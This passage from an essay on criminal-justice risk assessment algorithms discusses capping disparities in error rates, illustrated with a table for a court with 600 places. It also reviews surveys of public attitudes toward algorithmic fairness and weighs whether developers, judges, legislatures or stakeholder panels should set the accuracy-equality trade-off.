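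Model multiplicity also weakens one defence of unequal scores. A developer who can choose among equally accurate models can't say that accuracy required the one with the widest gap between racial groups.

### A tolerance instead of a weight

Wu and colleagues propose that developers state openly how much inequality they will accept. False negative rates may differ between groups, but only up to a set tolerance. Within that limit, the developer minimises a weighted sum of errors. For the court with 600 places, if a false negative is someone whom the court releases and police later rearrest, the results would be:

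| Largest gap allowed in false negative rates | Detained from A | Detained from B | Additional expected rearrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| 10 points | 237 | 363 | 11 |
| 5 points | 255 | 345 | 17 |
| 0 points | 273 | 327 | 22 |

Allowing a gap of 5 points avoids about a quarter of the loss that exact equality would cause. It also gives the public a specific limit to dispute, since anyone can ask why it is 5 and not 3 or 10.

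The proposal's final formula counts only false negatives, so a court could satisfy it perfectly by labelling everyone high-risk. An earlier formula in the same paper avoids this problem by counting both false negatives and false positives. A limit on false negatives also doesn't directly control false positives, which were the subject of ProPublica's best-known complaint about COMPAS. Wu and colleagues' example of a tolerance applies to predicted recidivism rates rather than error rates. If the court's detention rates could differ by at most 5 percentage points, it would detain 275 people from A and 325 from B, with about 23 additional rearrests.

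Wu and colleagues themselves raise the further objection that a developer usually knows in advance which group will end up on the worse side of the permitted gap. A tolerance of 5 points can therefore mean that one particular group stays 5 points worse off, even though the rule may sound neutral.

### What the public prefers

Surveys are one way to decide how much weight to give to removing a disparity, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) asked 163 people, recruited mainly through social media, about a program that was much more likely to rate Black defendants high-risk, even among people who would not reoffend. Removing the disparity would make the program less accurate, which could mean more crime or more needless jailing. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers favoured removing the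 disparity, men averaged 3.9 and women 5.0.

Pierson also surveyed 87 computer science students before and after an hour of lecture and discussion. Men averaged 4.4 both times, while women's average fell from 5.3 to 5.0. More than 90% of the students said at least one of their views on algorithmic fairness had changed, but their views didn't consistently converge. These samples were small and unrepresentative, and Pierson couldn't compare racial groups.

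A bail experiment with 595 Americans seems to suggest the opposite. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told some participants about an algorithm that treated everyone equally. Others read about one that was more likely to recommend release for members of historically marginalised groups than for other people with similar charges and records, or about one that favoured historically privileged groups. Participants rated equal treatment highest and, overall, rated the other two algorithms equally badly. Telling participants about past injustice made no detectable difference.

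The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Pierson described a racial disparity and asked about removing it, while Lima and colleagues described similar people and asked about treating them differently. Adjusting scores by race does both. Someone could approve of the first description and reject the second, so a survey that uses only one of them will probably overstate support or opposition. Neither study told participants how much accuracy would be lost for a given reduction in disparity. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) proposes a way to produce adjusted forecasts, but says that how real stakeholders would react to them is unknown.

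People may be more willing to accept a trade-off when the decision is about who gets help. In a poll about rides to court, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found broad support for giving some weight to distributing rides evenly. Democrats and Republicans had similar preferences on average, but people within each party disagreed widely.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't prove that the weight the majority prefers is fair. In the bail experiment, non-white participants rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups more highly than white participants did. About two-thirds of participants in the wider study were white, so the overall average mostly reflects their views. If courts adopted that average, the size of each group would partly determine how much the smaller group's interests count. A majority can also be misinformed about what a policy would do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat such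 preferences as "but one input" into policy, which seems right. Surveys can show whether a policy would have public support and which trade-offs people haven't understood, but the choice of weight still needs to be justified.

### Who should decide?

If nobody else chooses the objective, developers do, because a model can't be trained without one. They understand the options best, but defendants and victims can't vote them out. Russell notes that vendors often own the tools and some avoid the subject of racial bias entirely. Pierson adds that computer scientists are demographically unrepresentative, which matters if, for example, men and women tend to weigh accuracy and disparity differently.

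Judges see facts about a defendant that no tool records, and they have to answer for their decisions in public. But if each judge chose how to weigh accuracy against equal distribution, two people with the same record could face different rules in neighbouring courtrooms. Judges are better placed to make and explain exceptions in unusual cases than to set the general rule.

A legislature can set one rule for everyone, and voters can remove its members. But it can also leave the hard tradeoff to officials. Congress told the Justice Department to reduce disparities in the federal prison tool as far as possible, but didn't say how much accuracy the department could give up. Officials then had to choose the cut points. People in jail or prison also have little influence over legislatures, which answer to majorities.

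Russell would give the decision to a wide coalition of affected people and communities, probation officers, prosecutors, judges and political leaders. Something similar happened on a small scale when stakeholders kept race and postcode out of the arraignment tool that Berk and colleagues were developing. A panel can include people whom a legislature might overlook, such as crime victims and people who have been in jail. But someone has to choose its members, and "stakeholders" is a vague word when it covers people with conflicting interests. The panel also needs a rule for deciding when its members can't agree.

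It is probably best to divide the work. Developers would publish the frontier, measured in rearrests and detentions, and the choices they made before calculating it. A panel with real representation from the people most affected would recommend a point on the frontier and give reasons. The legislature, or a local body that voters can remove, would adopt or reject the recommendation within constitutional limits and review it as new data arrived.

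Some of the people most affected would reject every point on the frontier. Russell quotes campaigners who argue that no system for predicting criminality can be free of racial bias, because the category of criminality is biased. A panel that can only choose a weight cannot act on that view, so the elected body should first ask whether to use a risk tool at all.
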